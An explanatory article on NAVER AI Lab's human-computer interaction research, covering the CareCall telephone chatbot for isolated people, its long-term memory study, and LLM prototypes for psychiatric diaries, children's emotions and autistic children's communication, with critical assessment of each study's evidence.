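# NAVER AI Lab's human-computer interaction group and its studies of people using large language models

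## The research group and how it studies people using AI

NAVER AI Lab is the research lab of the Korean internet company NAVER. Young-Ho Kim, a computer scientist who first trained as a designer, leads its group in human-computer interaction (HCI), the design of computer systems and the study of how people use them. Much of the group's recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT. The researchers build tools on these models and study how people use them. They also study CareCall, a NAVER telephone service that uses an LLM to make check-up calls to socially isolated people for Korean local governments. Many of the studies deal with health care, disability support and personal record-keeping, where a chatbot's mistake can do more damage than in casual chat.

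### Aims and place in the company

The group describes itself and recruits on NAVER AI Lab's *Human-Computer Interaction Research* page. The page lists four interests: interactive systems that use AI, digital health and well-being, the accessibility and safety of AI, and LLM-driven systems together with "empathetic agents". It does not define "empathetic agents", but judging by the group's papers, the phrase means roughly chatbots whose replies strike people as understanding when they talk about their feelings and troubles. This meaning implies nothing about whether the chatbots feel anything.

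The group does academic research inside a company. Its scientists work at NAVER's main office in Seongnam, near Seoul, propose their own research agendas and can work with NAVER's product teams. Applicants for research posts must have a PhD, or expect one within three months, and three full papers as first or corresponding author in the past six years at a short list of venues. At least two of the papers must have appeared at CHI, a leading peer-reviewed HCI conference. The list also includes CSCW, which centres on cooperative and social computing.

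The lab regularly works with NAVER Cloud, the company's cloud-computing arm, which is listed as a separate affiliation on the papers. In NAVER AI Lab's list of publications, Kim appears under the lab, while several of its other researchers had both affiliations in 2023. Kim directed ten CHI papers from 2023 to 2026, by the rough test explained below, and six of them have a co-author from NAVER Cloud. The people who study NAVER's systems therefore often write papers with colleagues from the business side, which gives them access that outsiders lack but also an interest in the result.

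The lab was doing HCI research before Kim joined. NAVER's *HCI and More Research Areas* lists four CHI 2021 papers with Minsuk Chang of the lab as an author, from when Kim was still at the University of Maryland. Kim was publishing from NAVER by May 2022. The recruitment page doesn't list a head of the group, but the lab's list still gives NAVER AI Lab as Kim's affiliation on a CHI 2026 paper. Affiliations on papers can be months out of date, so this does not rule out a change later in 2026.

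### Who writes the papers

The lab lists 26 HCI papers at CHI over four years. In this field, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author usually supervises it. The corresponding author is responsible for the paper after publication. These roles roughly distinguish the papers Kim directed from those where Kim was one of several collaborators.

| CHI | Papers on the lab's list | Kim last or corresponding author | Kim another co-author | Without Kim |
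|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2026 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 10 | 15 | 1 |

The total number of papers doubled, but Kim still directed two or three a year. Nearly all the growth came from collaborations, in which a university team probably contributed more to the question and the method. Sang Won Lee of Virginia Tech, for example, is last author on three of the eight papers from 2026. One of the papers Kim directed won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2025. It describes AACessTalk, a communication aid for minimally verbal autistic children and their parents.

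The test is imperfect because the list rarely marks corresponding authors, so ten is a minimum. A CHI 2025 study of public agencies and CareCall also counts as "collaborator" under the test because Kim is its second author and Daniel Epstein of the University of California, Irvine, is its last, even though CareCall is NAVER's own service.

University researchers, mostly doctoral students, lead the work. All 18 papers from 2023 to 2025 list a first author with a university affiliation: seven from KAIST (a Korean science and technology university), four from Toronto, three from Irvine, two from Michigan, and one each from Seoul National University and the University of Texas at Austin. Some of these researchers did the work as NAVER interns. Some of the partnerships began before these papers. Eunkyung Jo, who led the three CareCall papers, and Hwajung Hong, a co-author of several papers on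 journaling and autism, had already worked with Kim on a 2019 study of autistic adolescents who recorded their own habits, according to the *Young-Ho Kim* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography.

### From self-tracking to language models

Kim came to LLMs through self-tracking, the practice of recording one's own steps, meals, sleep or moods. Seoul National University's profile *Young-Ho Kim* lists a degree in visual communication design, a little over a year as an interface designer, and then a doctorate in computer science, finished in 2019. During the doctorate, *OmniTrack* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2017) presented a phone app that lets people build their own trackers, combining manual entries with data from devices such as a Fitbit. Existing apps mostly fixed in advance what a person could record. OmniTrack removed that limit, but entering data by hand still took effort, and speech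 looked like a way to reduce it. *Data@Hand* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021), from Kim's time at Maryland, let people explore their Fitbit data by combining touch with spoken commands, such as a request to compare two seasons' sleep. It interpreted the commands with hand-written grammar rules and keyword lists, which fail when someone chooses an unexpected word and need additions for every new type of data. Programmers therefore could not write rules in advance for every tracker that people might invent with an app like OmniTrack. At NAVER, *Leveraging Pre-Trained Language Models to Streamline Natural Language Interaction for Self-Tracking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead used GPT-3, an LLM from the American company OpenAI, for the interpretation.

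### What a prompt does

An LLM learns from a very large amount of text, then replies by continuing the text it receives. That text, called the prompt, consists of the instructions, examples and conversation so far. Developers can steer a model by changing the prompt, without further training, so a small HCI team can build a working chatbot in weeks.

The 2022 self-tracking system uses GPT-3 to turn a person's sentence into a table entry. If someone says, "I did push-ups for three repetitions at light intensity", the software has to record the exercise as push-ups, the repetitions as 3 and the intensity as light. The prompt contains ten example sentences with their fields filled in correctly, followed by the new sentence. GPT-3 then fills in the fields for the new sentence. A new user has no past entries to use as examples, so the researchers prepared 504 artificial ones across 24 trackers.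 GPT-3 drafted them and four of the researchers corrected mismatches. For each new sentence, the software chooses the five examples most like it and the five least like it. Once the user has entries for that tracker, the user's own entries replace the most similar examples.

A chatbot needs one more step because a conversation has many turns. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe a program that keeps a fixed opening text, which gives the chatbot a role and a list of things to find out. A "sleep expert", for instance, should find out when the person went to bed, how long they took to fall asleep, whether they woke in the night, when they got up and how they rate their sleep from 1 to 10. At every turn, the program sends the LLM this opening followed by the whole conversation so far, and the LLM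 writes the next message.

Two features of this loop matter for nearly all the group's studies. First, the LLM has no information about a particular person beyond what the prompt contains. For a chatbot to recall last week's conversation, its developers have to add a long-term memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations and supplies them to the LLM in later ones. Second, an LLM isn't guaranteed to follow its prompt. Wei and colleagues warn that LLM-driven chatbots can make errors or drift from their task. An older scripted chatbot can't drift, since it has only the lines its programmer wrote, but people find it rigid and may tire of it over time. Much of the group's design work aims to keep chatbots on task without making them rigid.

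### What each kind of study can establish

The group's evidence comes from a service in public use, from trials of prototypes, and from experiments and model tests.

Interviews and conversation logs from a live service cover people who have their own reasons for using it, or for putting up with it, and an institution that has to act on what they tell it. No other design is as good at revealing problems that nobody thought to test for, such as extra work for staff or requests that the service cannot meet. It is much weaker at establishing cause and effect. If the logs show that people who talk to a chatbot for longer also disclose more about their health, long conversations may draw people out, or talkative people may have disclosed as much to anyone. Researchers cannot tell which from the logs without a comparison group. People who gave up early are also hard to find for interviews, so the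 interviews overrepresent people who found the service useful. Outsiders can seldom check the analysis because the logs contain private conversations.

In a prototype trial, a small number of people try a new tool, sometimes for an hour in a laboratory and sometimes in a field study, where they use it in their ordinary lives for days or weeks. To develop OmniTrack, Kim and colleagues interviewed 12 people who kept records of themselves, examined 62 tracking apps, had ten people try the prototype, fixed the problems they found, and then gave it to 21 people for three weeks. These trials can show whether people understand a tool, what they do with it and where it breaks. OmniTrack's users built trackers ranging from a simple mood log to a detailed record of daily activity, and made configuration mistakes that the designers could then address.

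Such a trial cannot give reliable rates. In the Data@Hand study, 12 of 13 long-term Fitbit users told Kim and colleagues they were willing to keep using the app. Even if all 12 meant it, the usual 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 reaches down to about 64%. People also tend to be polite to researchers about the researchers' own invention, and saying they will keep using an app doesn't commit them to doing so.

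Small trials are even less informative about safety. If a tool harms a share *p* of its users, independently of one another, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* users is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 21 users, this chance is above 5% for any *p* below about 13%. So even if researchers notice every incident, a three-week trial of that size with no incidents is compatible with a tool that would seriously upset one user in eight. Small trials of chatbots for patients or children can find hazards, but they can't show that those hazards are rare.

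Controlled experiments are better at identifying causes, because the researchers vary one thing, keep the rest the same and compare the outcomes. Wei and colleagues wrote four versions of a prompt by crossing two ways of listing the wanted information with two settings for the chatbot's personality. They had 48 people talk to chatbots about sleep, food, work and exercise, with each person using only one version. If the groups are otherwise alike, a difference between their conversations comes from the prompt. But with about 12 people per version, only fairly large differences will stand out from the ordinary variation between people.

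Recruiting online makes larger studies practical but less realistic. For *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (2026), Thitaree Tanprasert and colleagues, including Kim, recruited 148 undergraduates through the platform Prolific and kept the data of 144. They came from 39 fields of study and were about 25 years old on average. All were fluent in English, 135 had used LLM applications before, and each took part in a single session. Results from this group may hold for students, but they are a poor guide to how an isolated 80-year-old will treat a telephone chatbot in the sixth week of use.

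Model tests score an LLM's output against known answers, without human participants. They are cheap to run, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times. Kim and colleagues ran their 504 artificial entries through GPT-3 under five conditions, for a total of 2,520 trials. With no examples in the prompt, the model got every field right, excluding free-text descriptions, in 26% of cases. Ten artificial examples from other trackers raised this to 43%, and it reached 58% when two of the ten came from the user's own tracker. Including more of the user's entries brought no further gain. The comparison is clean and makes a good case for putting examples in the prompt. The percentages are less trustworthy because the test sentences came from the same GPT-3-written set as the artificial examples. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic test needs sentences from people, which are probably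 messier and harder to interpret.

Findings from all of these designs also become dated. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on LLMs from CHI between 2020 and 2024. It found that researchers often worried about validity and reproducibility, yet overwhelmingly studied closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the provider. The 2022 self-tracking test ran on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat it exactly. Current models are also far more capable, so error rates from the early studies are a poor guide to what a chatbot would get wrong today. Findings about what people chose to tell a chatbot, and who they thought would read it, should date more slowly.

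## Studies of CareCall, a telephone service in public use

CareCall started as a symptom checker for the pandemic. *CareCall* (2020) describes a program that telephoned people in Korea and Japan who had been in contact with COVID-19 patients. It called twice a day and asked yes-or-no questions about fever and breathing. In three months of use, its false-alarm rate was 0.9%, and it missed one case. That program only had to recognise a few answers. The later service, the subject of three CHI papers, holds an open conversation about a person's day, which makes a missed case much harder to define.

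The new purpose came from a Korean law on preventing "lonely deaths", the deaths of isolated people who live alone. NAVER launched the LLM version in Haeundae, a district of Busan, in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, according to the company's account of the research (Kim, 2024). *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 of Korea's 226 municipalities were trying it by May 2022. The follow-up study, *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), reports around 6,000 users by October.

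### One call in 2022

CareCall phoned each user once or twice a week, and a female voice opened the conversation. Speech-recognition software turned the user's answer into text. A program then picked 20 relevant dialogues from a large collection of examples, added the conversation so far, and sent this prompt to HyperCLOVA, NAVER's LLM. HyperCLOVA wrote the next line, and the voice spoke it. This repeated for up to 15 exchanges, but the program ended the call sooner if the user seemed uninterested.

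The developers steered the chatbot mainly through example dialogues. People wrote a small set, a model generated many more from them, and crowdworkers flagged and fixed the errors. The chatbot in these dialogues is a polite AI caller that turns down requests it cannot fulfil, such as playing a song or telephoning the user's daughter. The developers also fine-tuned HyperCLOVA (trained it further on a smaller set of text) to reduce unwanted phrases, such as impolite remarks and lines in which the chatbot talked as if it were the user's child. Both methods make such phrases less likely but cannot rule them out.

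Jo and colleagues write that HyperCLOVA has 82 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The 2024 paper says that CareCall used a version with 6.9 billion, which replied faster, and describes this model as already fine-tuned on the example dialogues. Neither paper explains the difference in size. Perhaps the larger figure is for the biggest HyperCLOVA model, not the one CareCall used. If so, many of CareCall's mistakes came from a model that was small even by the standards of the time.

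After the call, other software rated the user's meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise as positive, negative or unknown, based on what the user had said. It also raised an alert for possible emergencies such as chest pain, dizziness, high fever or trouble breathing. A teleoperator could see the results and play the recording on a web page. In Seoul, the teleoperator listened for signs of trouble, telephoned the person if something seemed wrong, and wrote a report for the local welfare services if the problem needed more than a call.

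### Gains for teleoperators and users

The 2023 paper, which won a Best Paper Award at CHI, is about Seoul's pilot of June to August 2022. The pilot covered 301 people in their 40s to 60s who lived alone, most of them on a basic welfare benefit. Jo and colleagues sat in on six 40-minute workshops that the city government held with 14 of these users, and took notes. They then interviewed five users, five teleoperators and ten of the NAVER staff who built and ran CareCall. They give the total as 34 people, but the five interviewed users came from the workshops, so there were probably 29 different people.

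Teleoperators told the researchers that CareCall saved them work. Each looked after 20 to 28 people and worked 16 hours a week. One, who had to check on 26 people twice a week, doubted she could have made the calls herself, because people wander off the subject and a call can last half an hour. If every call lasted that long, her 52 weekly calls would take 26 hours, whereas recordings of 52 three-minute calls take about two and a half hours to play.

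That saving is measured against having people make the same calls, which nobody was doing. Seoul hired 14 part-time workers to monitor CareCall's calls, which came on top of the check-up calls that most users already got from public officers. The pilot therefore gave users more frequent contact but required some extra staff, and it did not show that a city could provide the existing level of care with fewer people.

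The teleoperators also felt that they came to know people better. Because the conversations were open-ended, they learned things from the recordings that a fixed questionnaire about fever would mostly have missed, such as who had a job and friends and who spent most of the day in bed. They used this to decide whom to follow closely. Two teleoperators learned from calls that users had been in hospital, and got in touch with them.

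Several users said that the calls made them less lonely. One had hardly anyone to talk to after losing a job, and another enjoyed being asked about his drawing. Some preferred the AI to a person because they found public officers' calls perfunctory or felt guilty about adding to an officer's workload. One user with depression found it uncomfortable to turn down friends' invitations and had no such worry with an AI. These are believable accounts of why someone might like the calls, but nobody measured loneliness before and after. The workshops also took only people who had used CareCall for at least two months and missed no more than a week of calls, so they probably left out people who hated the service and had stopped answering.

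### What local governments and users asked for

Some local governments wanted CareCall to give a dementia screening questionnaire, and others wanted it to check whether people were taking their medicine. The developers said no because training on more examples could make the chatbot more likely to ask a question but could not guarantee that it would. The chatbot might therefore skip items in a screening test at random, which would make the test of little use to a doctor.

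They also had trouble with much simpler things. Early in development, the chatbot kept inviting people to go hiking or sing karaoke, although the example dialogues contained no such invitations. It once told a user to stay healthy to avoid burdening the family. One engineer thought it had answered "Congratulations!" to someone who felt unwell. One designer pointed out that with a scripted chatbot, the team would simply have edited the script.

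Adapting the calls to different groups also took a lot of work. CareCall was likely to answer a complaint of backache by saying that such things come with age, which may be fine for a 75-year-old but is odd for someone aged 45. The city of Ilsan had enrolled people with early dementia, and giving them a reassuring answer to "I'm so forgetful these days" would be a more serious mistake. Each new group needed its own example dialogues, and the developers considered creating them close to starting again.

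Users treated CareCall as a way to reach the government. They asked for lunch deliveries, for someone to go with them to the doctor, for money to pay the doctor, and for repairs to a fridge or a fan. The help they could get depended on who was monitoring the calls. In some municipalities the monitors were welfare officers, who could sign a person up for free meals, but Seoul's part-time teleoperators could only sympathise and pass the request on.

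Many users also wanted CareCall to call an ambulance if they collapsed. Some had diabetes or had survived strokes, and one had applied for every check-up call on offer for fear of dying alone. The developers refused this too, because they did not trust the detection software enough to promise that it would never miss an emergency. They also decided that the product was not for sending help. This seems the right decision, but a frightened person may well still believe that a weekly call from the city protects them.

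The technical problems would be easier to solve today. HyperCLOVA had none of the training that makes current LLMs good at following instructions, and a developer can now also use ordinary program code to decide which question comes next, as later prototypes from the group do. Better models would not solve the organizational problems, such as part-time teleoperators lacking the authority to order a lunch box.

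The 2023 account of what local governments wanted comes mostly from NAVER's designers, engineers and managers, since the researchers interviewed no municipal officials. Jo, Kim, Ok and Epstein examined the agencies' perspective in their CHI 2025 study. *Incorporating Multi-Stakeholder Perspectives in Evaluating and Auditing of Health Chatbots*, a workshop paper by Jo, Kim and colleagues, argues for involving the various parties in evaluating such systems.

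### Adding a memory

The most common complaint from Seoul was that CareCall retained nothing from one call to the next. It kept asking people who could barely walk whether they had exercised. It advised a man with a chronic condition to see a doctor, although he was already seeing one. After weeks of hearing the same voice, one user still felt he was talking to a stranger. The teleoperators had surveyed users' medical histories before the pilot, but the chatbot had no access to the answers.

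NAVER added long-term memory to CareCall in September 2022. After each call, an LLM wrote short sentences summarizing what the user had said, such as that she regularly went to a clinic for leg pain. Software compared the new sentences with the stored ones and deleted any that were no longer true, so that CareCall would not keep asking about a flu the user had recovered from. The prompt for the next call included the stored sentences. The LLM could use them to ask how the user's leg was, but it didn't have to, and no separate step checked whether the user would welcome the question.

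The memory covered only health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets. To choose these topics, the developers studied 721 calls with 100 users and 102 calls made by human officers, and asked officers for advice. Early versions also stored facts about family, but the developers removed these because the subject was sensitive for people living alone. They also removed hobbies after several users disliked the questions and one replied that he or she lived from hand to mouth and had no such luxury. Workshop participants in Seoul had wanted more talk about hobbies and films, but the workshops drew the most regular users, who may not have been representative.

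### Whether people disclosed more

To find out what the memory changed, Jo and colleagues compared 1,252 call logs from two groups, covering each person's first ten weeks. One group of 66 people had CareCall with memory from the start, and the other group of 81 only ever had the version without it. The groups came from different districts of the same two cities. The researchers read the transcripts and marked every exchange in which a user disclosed something, separating bare answers ("I'm not feeling well") from details ("I still have some pain in my legs").

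| Share of calls containing | With memory (576 calls) | Without memory (676 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a health problem | 59% | 27% |
| Details of medical treatment | 32% | 13% |
| Details of meals | 18% | 4% |
| Details of sleep | 11% | 8% |
| Details of physical activity | 12% | 22% |
| Hobbies | 3% | 7% |
| Thanks to the chatbot | 88% | 50% |

All the differences except those for sleep and hobbies are statistically significant. People with the memory version talked much more about their health and less about exercise. A call has room for only 15 exchanges, so questions about a knee problem from last week leave less time for other topics. Calls averaged 88 seconds with memory and 75 without.

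People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which also differed in ways other than memory. The calls without memory date from March to May 2022 and those with memory from September to December. CareCall was better known by the later period, and ChatGPT was available at the very end of it. Women made up 74% of the group with memory and 60% of the group without it.

A bigger worry is that the researchers excluded 27 people from the memory group because CareCall had never brought up a memory with them. People who say little give the software little to remember, so this probably removed some of the quietest users from only that group. A rough calculation suggests that the exclusion can't explain the whole gap. If the 27 had taken as many calls as the others and never given a detail about their health, the memory group's figure would fall from 59% to about 42%, still well above the other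 group's 27%. With more plausible assumptions, it would be around 50%.

It is less clear that the memory made people more willing to talk. A chatbot that remembers a clinic visit asks whether the person is still seeing the doctor, and a "yes" counts as a disclosure about medical care. By that measure, 85% of calls with memory contained such a disclosure, compared with 45% of calls without memory. Repeating an old fact also counted. Jo and colleagues reasonably defend this because a weekly "still hurts" is useful to a health worker. But counting answers this way means that part of the effect comes from asking better questions, and a nurse's list of questions for each person might achieve much the same.

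There is some evidence that attitudes changed. Within the memory group, each additional question based on a memory was associated with a 7.7% increase in detailed disclosures per call. Causation could run both ways, since people who open up also give the chatbot more to ask about. The individual stories are more persuasive. One man angrily called CareCall an answering machine in the fourth call, but by the ninth he was talking about his psychiatric medication. One of the nine users interviewed about the memory version said he had answered only yes or no until the chatbot began asking about his pills and his doctor. Another found the calls more caring than people, saying that even a family can't remember everything.

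### Reminders that people did not want

A chatbot with memory of past calls can be worse for someone with an incurable condition than one without it. An 86-year-old woman told CareCall in the second call that she was too old for her back to get better. It kept asking about her back in later calls, and she kept giving the same answer. Another user had lost most of her teeth, and the chatbot asked how they were, as if they might recover. The memory stored the complaint but not that it was permanent or that the person was tired of discussing it.

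Jo and colleagues suggest asking such people how they manage their symptoms instead of whether the symptoms have gone. They also propose letting health workers add notes to the prompt, for example that someone has a long-standing illness or does not want detailed questions about it. These notes would have drawn on Seoul's medical survey, which went unused.

Two of the nine interviewees objected on other grounds. One thought that CareCall should pretend not to know that he had been ill. The other found it too personal when the chatbot asked which medicine he took, so on most calls he just said that he was doing all right. CareCall's memory was meant to draw out more information, but it led him to withhold it, and his record would presumably look like that of a healthy man.

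All the users had agreed to the collection of their health information before they started, but the chatbot's memory made the collection obvious. Vaguer references might soften this, but Jo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Samuel Rhys Cox and colleagues in which a chatbot that only alluded to people's earlier words left them doubting that it had understood. One that repeated or paraphrased those words seemed more intelligent but raised more privacy concerns. A delete button, the usual remedy in consumer products, could remove a symptom that a health worker needed to see. It seems possible to let people stop the chatbot from mentioning a subject while the worker still sees it, as long as they know the worker can.

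### NAVER staff studying a NAVER product

Jo did both studies as an intern at NAVER AI Lab. All the other authors except Epstein worked for NAVER or its cloud company, which sells CareCall. NAVER staff also helped recruit participants. In the 2023 study, interviews with the developers took 430 of the 910 minutes, and interviews with users took 230.

The company had no ethics board, so the researchers had their interview plans approved by a public board affiliated with the Ministry of Health and Welfare. This approval only partly addresses the conflict of interest, because such a board protects participants but does not check whether the researchers asked hard enough questions or drew fair conclusions.

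The papers report the rude remarks, the refused requests, the woman with the bad back and the user who repeatedly hung up because she thought she was hearing a recording. A company has little reason to invent any of this, so the unfavourable findings are easy to believe. The favourable ones need more caution, especially those about loneliness, which rest on what regular users told people connected with the service or the city. Twelve of the 14 workshop participants were men, and in 2023 the researchers had no access to call logs to compare with what people said. The 2024 study had access to call logs and included more women.

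The 2023 and 2024 papers do not show whether CareCall prevents lonely deaths or gets people to a doctor sooner. A city could test this by enrolling districts in random order and comparing hospital admissions, welfare referrals and the time it takes someone to notice a problem. CareCall had thousands of users by late 2022, so such a trial was probably feasible for every outcome except deaths, which are too rare.

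### CareCall in late 2026

CareCall is becoming a more ordinary commercial product. NAVER Cloud recently gave it separate terms of service, according to 유 (2026) in *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다*, a 3 November report for the Korean news outlet Newsway. The service has so far centred on local governments and is expanding into private health care. NAVER is also extending its partnerships to dementia prevention and care based on body-composition data, which 유 interprets as part of a plan to connect the company's medical AI, electronic medical records and health-data businesses.

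In the municipalities that Jo and colleagues studied, a public officer or a worker hired for the city listened to the calls and could at least report a problem to the welfare office. A private customer would have to arrange its own follow-up. Linking the chatbot to medical records would also change what its memory means to users, because it could bring up things they had never told it.

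## Trials of prototype tools with patients, children and families

*MindfulDiary* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes an app in which psychiatric patients keep a diary by chatting with an LLM, and their psychiatrists can read the conversations before appointments. Taewan Kim of KAIST led the project as an intern at NAVER AI Lab, and the team included psychiatrists. Diary tools make up 13 of the 45 studies in *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of LLM systems that help people record and understand their emotions.

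### Keeping a diary by conversation

Before building the app, the researchers interviewed six psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, who said that depressed patients wrote little in paper diaries. One recalled hospital patients who had a big argument with another patient and wrote only that they had felt bad. A chatbot can ask what happened, but the clinicians also worried that an LLM would say something unsuitable. Putting rules for every situation into a single long prompt makes the model more likely to fail to follow some of them.

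Kim and colleagues therefore used dialogue stage control. They divided the conversation into stages, wrote a short prompt for each, and had a program send the LLM only the instructions for the current stage. Three stages cover an ordinary session: rapport building (small talk about the day), exploration (questions about events, thoughts and feelings) and wrap-up. A fourth, "sensitive topic", is for conversations about self-harm and suicide.

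Every message from the patient triggers two requests to GPT-4. The first contains the whole conversation, the number of turns so far, the current stage and criteria for choosing a stage, and GPT-4 returns a summary and a recommended stage. The program then sends the instructions for that stage, the summary and the last six messages, and GPT-4 writes the reply. In an invented example, a patient writes, "I slept until noon again." GPT-4 recommends staying in rapport building, and the reply asks what she did after getting up. She answers that she argued with her sister on the phone. GPT-4 now recommends exploration, and the next reply asks what about the argument still bothers her. When she says she is going to bed, the program moves to wrap-up and the chatbot asks if she wants to add anything. If she had written that she hoped not to wake up, GPT-4 should have recommended the sensitive-topic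 stage.

A weakness of the design is that the program enforces the stages but relies on an LLM to judge which one applies. If GPT-4 mistakes a veiled remark about suicide for a sign of tiredness, it never receives the instructions for dealing with suicide. To look for such failures, five psychiatrists and three clinical psychologists played patients and hinted at self-harm. Five hospital patients close to discharge then tried the chatbot while a clinician approved or replaced each message before it reached them.

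### Signs of self-harm

In the main trial, patients began each session with a version of the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression scale, and a question about recent self-harm or suicide attempts. If the answers showed at least moderate thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or a recent suicide attempt, the app alerted psychiatrists and offered material for easing stress and anxiety instead of the chatbot. The app also alerted psychiatrists when a conversation entered the sensitive-topic stage, so they could watch it and step in. In that stage, the chatbot had instructions to sympathize, ask gently how serious the thoughts were, and urge anyone with intense thoughts or a specific plan to go to a hospital or call a helpline.

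The researchers also watched every conversation live during each patient's first week and reviewed later ones within 12 hours. One patient repeatedly mentioned suicide and self-harm. A specialist contacted her, and the team suspended her use of the app for three days, until a clinic had reassessed her.

The trial tested MindfulDiary with a research team on call, and few clinics could supervise an app this closely. Psychiatrists also excluded the patients at highest risk, who were unusually impulsive or had specific intentions of self-harm or suicide, and people with a history of psychotic, substance-related, neurodevelopmental or neurological disorders. Even so, 282 messages, about 6% of the total, came from the sensitive-topic stage. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of these were false alarms or how many warning signs GPT-4 missed, which a hospital would need to know before relying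 on the alerts.

### What patients wrote and psychiatrists read

The trial lasted four weeks and started with 36 outpatients who had major depressive disorder. Eight dropped out for lack of time or interest. The other 28 were aged 12 to 28, with an average age of 17.6, and half had severe symptoms. They wrote on 18 of the 28 days on average, for about seven minutes at a time.

The study's rules partly explain this regularity. Patients got a reminder after missing three days in a row and had to leave the study if they did not respond, so everyone who finished must have written on at least seven days. Patients could also earn about $60 for taking part, though the payment did not depend on how much they wrote. Still, 28 of 36 is a good result for people whose illness reduces their motivation. Several said the questions helped when they would have got stuck alone, and one said chatting with the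 AI became a habit.

Five psychiatrists used a web dashboard that showed PHQ-9 scores, summaries written by GPT-4 and the full conversations. On the morning of an appointment, they spent five to ten minutes on each patient, reading the scores and summaries first and then the conversations if something had changed. One was glad to read about good days, because patients seldom mention them in a consultation and whether they occur matters in depression. Another thought a chatbot could question a patient's harsh account of her mother without seeming to take the mother's side. The diaries also covered the weeks between visits, which psychiatrists normally can't observe.

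The psychiatrists also had concerns about the summaries, which lost the tone and pace of speech that they use to assess a patient's mental state. After one patient asked his psychiatrist, "Have you seen what I wrote?", a psychiatrist pointed out that some people might exaggerate their distress to manipulate a doctor or parent. Another feared that people with delusions would reread their entries and take them as confirmation, especially if the LLM's summary emphasized the delusion. The trial could not test this fear because it excluded people with psychotic disorders.

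### Whose words are in the diary

Kim and colleagues consider it a strength that GPT-4 offered patients new perspectives. In one conversation, it suggested to a 19-year-old that studying could be an investment in the future. She repeated the phrase and later resolved to concentrate on her studies, after GPT-4 suggested she bring the pride she felt in a computer game to her schoolwork. This may well have helped her, but a psychiatrist who read only the summary could mistake GPT-4's idea for the patient's own and conclude that she was thinking more hopefully than she was.

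In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) studied a tool that puts even more of the LLM's words into a diary. It turns a few keywords into sentences or continues an entry the user has begun. In a ten-day trial, the 24 users used its suggestions to see their experiences from several angles, but they also relied on the suggestions too much, often preferring the LLM's description of an emotion to their own. Using the LLM's phrases may do little harm in a private diary, but a psychiatrist who looks for signs of illness in a patient's choice of words needs to know which words are the patient's.

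In *ExploreSelf* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2024), people wrote about a personal problem themselves, and an LLM generated questions based on what they had written. They decided which questions to pursue, and the 19 participants valued this control over where their reflection went. But such freedom takes effort, which depression makes difficult. ExploreSelf might have been too much work for one MindfulDiary patient, who used to worry about what to write next and liked that he could tell the chatbot about his day and get back a well-organized diary entry.

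### Prompting children to talk about feelings

*ChaCha* (2023) applies dialogue stage control to a chatbot for children, who are still learning to describe their emotions. The chatbot, which runs on GPT-4, gets to know the child, asks about something that happened, and helps the child name the feelings involved. If the feelings are unpleasant, it looks for something the child could do about the problem. If they are pleasant, it suggests writing the event down. Afterwards it encourages the child to tell a parent. In a separate stage, it directs children with serious problems to people who can help.

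Twenty children aged 8 to 12 each used ChaCha in one supervised laboratory session. They told it about topics such as family trips and personal achievements, and saw it as a close friend. This suggests that children of this age will talk to such a chatbot, at least while it is new. It also makes overreliance a reasonable worry, since a child who sees a chatbot as a friend may have less reason to approach a parent. Researchers cannot tell from one session whether ChaCha's encouragement to tell a parent counteracts this. They would have to follow families for months to find out whether the children talked to their parents more or less.

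Privacy from parents is a harder problem. Some children may be open with a chatbot because their parents cannot listen, but parents who see nothing of the conversation cannot help with bullying or abuse. An adult was on hand in the laboratory, but there might be none at home, where a child could ignore even a good suggestion to seek help.

GPT-4 had lapses in long conversations with the children. Current models handle such conversations much better, but the risks of overreliance may have grown, because a more fluent chatbot is easier to treat as a friend.

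### Word cards for children and hints for parents

Minimally verbal autistic children speak only a few words or fixed phrases, and many communicate with picture cards that represent words. Adults usually choose the cards in advance, so a child can say only what an adult expected. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) built *AACessTalk*, a tablet app that generates cards to fit the conversation and advises the parent. Nine autism experts and five parents helped design it. The experts said that parents often dominate these conversations and treat them as speech lessons.

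Parent and child first choose a topic, such as what happened that day. On the parent's turn, the app shows up to three hints, such as asking how the child felt, and the parent can tap one to see a possible sentence. The parent speaks, software transcribes the words, and pressing a large button passes the turn. The child then sees 16 cards. GPT-4 generates four topic words and four actions, and picks four emotions from a fixed list of 12. The last four cards are always "Yes", "No", "I don't know" and "How about you, mom/dad?" If none fits, the child can press a button for new cards. If GPT-4 classifies the parent's words as blaming the child, correcting an answer or asking too much at once, the app gives advice on the parent's next turn.

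Eleven children aged 5 to 15 used AACessTalk at home with a parent for two weeks. The pairs held 232 conversations, which averaged about four minutes and 2.7 exchanges. Choi and colleagues conclude that the app increased turn-taking, because parents in the earlier interviews had described conversations with one exchange at most. But those were different families, and nobody recorded how the 11 pairs talked beforehand. The families could also earn about $150, most of it for completing the two weeks, and the researchers advised them to use the app on at least nine days to complete the study.

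Parents followed a hint in 78% of their turns on average, but used only about 30% of the 1,979 hints because the app offered several at a time. The most common type of hint was to ask "what" for more detail. It made up 42% of the hints offered and about half of those used, so Choi and colleagues' claim that the hints helped parents move beyond habitual "what" questions is only partly true. Some parents did try other approaches. One mother had read about praising a child but had never done it, and when she tried it, she found that her son's face lit up.

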